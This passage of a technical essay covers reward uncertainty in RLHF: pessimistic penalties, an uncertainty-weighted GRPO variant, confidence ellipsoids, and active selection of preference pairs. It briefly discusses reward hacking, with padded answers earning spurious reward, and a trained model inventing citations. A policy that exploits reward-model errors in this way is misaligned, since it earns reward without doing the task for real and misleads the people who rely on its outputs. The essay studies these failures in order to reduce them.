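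Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary that can change the distribution of a response's reward but pays η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for doing so. Here η is also the coefficient of the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary can reduce its value to

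μ − σ²/(2η).

As η grows, this approaches the mean, so uncertainty makes little difference when the policy has to stay close to the reference. A standard error of 0.42 lowers it by 0.09 points if η = 1 and by 1.8 points if η = 0.05. Using one η for both purposes is a simplification, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, because how much to trust the reward model and how far to move the policy are separate decisions.

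They also show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. Averaging over the possible rewards in a standard Bayesian formulation of the same training problem gives μ + σ²/(2η), which favours uncertain responses. The minus sign comes from the decision to guard against errors. Their paper contains no experiments, but they cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking the lowest reward in an ensemble, a stricter form of pessimism, can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

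*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the paper's example, a concise answer gets a reward of 8 and a padded one a spurious 20. The group mean is 9, so the concise answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The modified method estimates an interval for each reward and shrinks the advantages of responses with wide intervals.

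This would weaken the push towards the padded answer. But the method still subtracts the unweighted mean, so the concise answer's advantage remains negative. The noise formula also makes the variance four times too large, because it divides the full width of the interval, rather than half the width, by the normal quantile.

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that reward hacking, the exploitation of the reward model's errors, decreased. However, their experiments test only how well the intervals identify accurate reward predictions, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. On the half of the test responses where each method gave the most certain predictions, their method explained 54% of the variance in HelpSteer ratings and 79% in UltraFeedback ratings, against 53% and 77% for the best alternatives. These intervals predict individual ratings, so disagreement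 among raters can make them wide even when we know the average rating precisely. A confidence ellipsoid describes only the error in the estimated parameters.

### Responses unlike the training data

Even if a confidence region is small and correct for the best linear reward on the chosen features, those features may not capture what matters to people.

Suppose that a trained language model starts to invent citations, which the accuracy and length features do not record, and that an invented citation lowers the log-odds of preference by 2. If the response with features (2,2) contains one, it is worse than the response with features (1,1) by 0.90. The estimated difference is still 1.10, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.33. With 100 times as many comparisons of the original kind, the interval would narrow to 1.08 to 1.12. The standard error depends only on z, so a change that leaves z the same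 cannot increase it.

Even when the features change, the lower bound may not help. Let the difference from the reference be k(1,1), where k measures how much longer and more accurate the response is. Both the estimate and its standard error are proportional to k, so the lower bound is 0.87k. Choosing by the lower bound therefore favours ever longer responses, just as choosing by the estimate does. If people like moderately long answers but dislike very long ones, the linear model is wrong at large k, and the ellipsoid does not account for that error.

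The variance penalty of Hahami and colleagues grows with k², so the penalised reward eventually stops rising. With η = 0.1, it peaks at k = 8.2. But this value depends on η and the number of comparisons, and is unrelated to the length at which people lose interest.

We can therefore use large standard errors to identify responses that differ from the training data in directions that are recorded but poorly covered. For other differences, we need new human judgements of the responses the trained model produces.

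### Choosing pairs to shrink the ellipsoid

The same covariance matrix can tell us which pairs to label next. D-optimal selection minimises the ellipsoid's volume by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. If we add one comparison with feature difference z and weight w = p̂(1 − p̂), the determinant becomes

det(Î + wzzᵀ) = det(Î)(1 + w zᵀΣz), with Σ = Î⁻¹.

The best pair to compare next is the one with the largest w zᵀΣz. This score is high when we are unsure of the reward difference and the annotator's choice is hard to predict.

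In the accuracy–length example, the score is 1/400 for a pair in which one response is both longer and more accurate, and 1/20 for a pair in which accuracy and length conflict. These are one over the number of labels that we already have of each kind. D-optimal selection therefore keeps asking about conflicting pairs until both kinds have 400 labels. If the fitted probabilities are right, 100 more labels would have these effects:

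| Additional labels | Area of the ellipse | Standard error of θ₁ + θ₂ | Standard error of θ₁ − θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.115 | 0.456 |
| 100 where one response is longer and more accurate | 89% | 0.103 | 0.456 |
| 100 where accuracy and length conflict | 41% | 0.115 | 0.186 |

When there are fewer comparisons than features, the determinant of Î is zero whichever comparisons are chosen. The usual remedy is to add a ridge term to Î, which makes the selection depend partly on the prior that the term represents.

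Choosing a batch of pairs is harder, because the value of each pair depends on the others in the batch. Shen, Sun and Ton approximate the solution. They give every candidate pair a weight, calculate how fast the determinant changes with each weight when all the candidates are included, and select the pairs with the largest derivatives. This is fast, but it can choose several pairs that provide similar information.

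Each round of their experiments started with 500 prompts and up to 20,000 candidate pairs, from which a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. They then retrained a small neural network on the features of a language model and applied the determinant to its last hidden layer. The alternative rules included choosing the pairs with the least predictable outcomes or the largest predicted reward gaps, and maximising the unweighted determinant. They evaluated each rule by how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

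D-optimal selection performed best on both measures, and it improved further with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Shen and colleagues report learning curves but do not state how many labels the method saves. They also found that all the methods learned faster when they could compare responses to different prompts, though these labels came from reward models, not people. They caution that the approach relies on informative features. If the network does not represent a property of the responses, D-optimal selection does not favor pairs that differ in it.

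### Whether a smaller volume is the right aim

Halving the standard error in any direction changes the determinant by the same factor, whether or not we will need that direction. Suppose we only use the reward model to compare responses in which the more accurate one is also longer. In the table above, 100 labels on conflicting pairs reduce the area of the ellipse by 59% but leave the standard error for these comparisons at 0.115. The other 100 labels reduce the area by only 11% but lower that standard error to 0.103.

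If we know which reward differences we need, we can target their variances directly. A new comparison z reduces the variance of a difference h by

w(hᵀΣz)² / (1 + w zᵀΣz).

We average this reduction over the differences of interest and label the pair with the largest average. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant partly because it doesn't require a list of these differences. This is an advantage when we can't predict which responses the model will score.

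Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the determinant ignores where an interval lies. If an interval is wide but entirely above zero, we already know which response people prefer. A narrower interval that includes zero leaves the question open. Their greedy rule therefore labels the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |θ̂·z|,

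which is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

They show how much this can matter with an example that has d unrelated kinds of comparison. The reward gap is 1 for every kind except one, where it is a small ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so every kind gets about as many as the hardest one needs. The total number of labels is proportional to d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d + 1/ε² for their rule. With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. D-optimal selection would also spread its labels evenly here, because its score for each kind is again one over the number of labels that kind already has.

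The advantage on real data was smaller. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear head to frozen features from Gemma 2, selected pairs in batches of 50 from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, D-optimal selection and three other baselines. D-optimal selection did well early on and then improved slowly. Zhao and Jun attribute the slow improvement to D-optimal selection not using the labels, but their formula for it includes weights computed from the current estimate, which depends on the labels. A more likely reason is that it keeps requesting labels for pairs whose order is already clear.

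They also used the fitted models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, their rule did better than all five baselines, but its gains over D-optimal selection were among the smaller gains, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Like Shen and colleagues, they do not report how many labels their rule saved.

Part of the reason may be that getting the sign of every reward difference right is not the best aim for choosing a response either. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, separating them at the 95% level takes roughly 1,500 direct comparisons, and picking the worse one loses only 0.1 in reward. Those labels would usually be more useful on pairs where a mistake loses more reward.

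Any rule that uses earlier labels to choose new pairs also undermines the ordinary coverage of the final ellipsoid. Zhao and Jun's second, more elaborate algorithm, which has a formal guarantee, addresses this by collecting new labels for all the pairs selected in its main rounds and fitting the final model only to the new labels. This restores the conditions for their confidence bound but doubles the number of labels those rounds require.

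Pessimism is the wrong rule for finding the best response while we are still collecting data. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining their confidence bounds with optimism, which favours responses with high upper bounds. In the example with 20 rarely compared responses, the lucky one had an estimated reward of 1.95 and an upper bound of 5.4, against 1.13 for A. Under optimism, we would send the lucky response back to annotators, and a few dozen more comparisons would probably show that it is no better than the reference.
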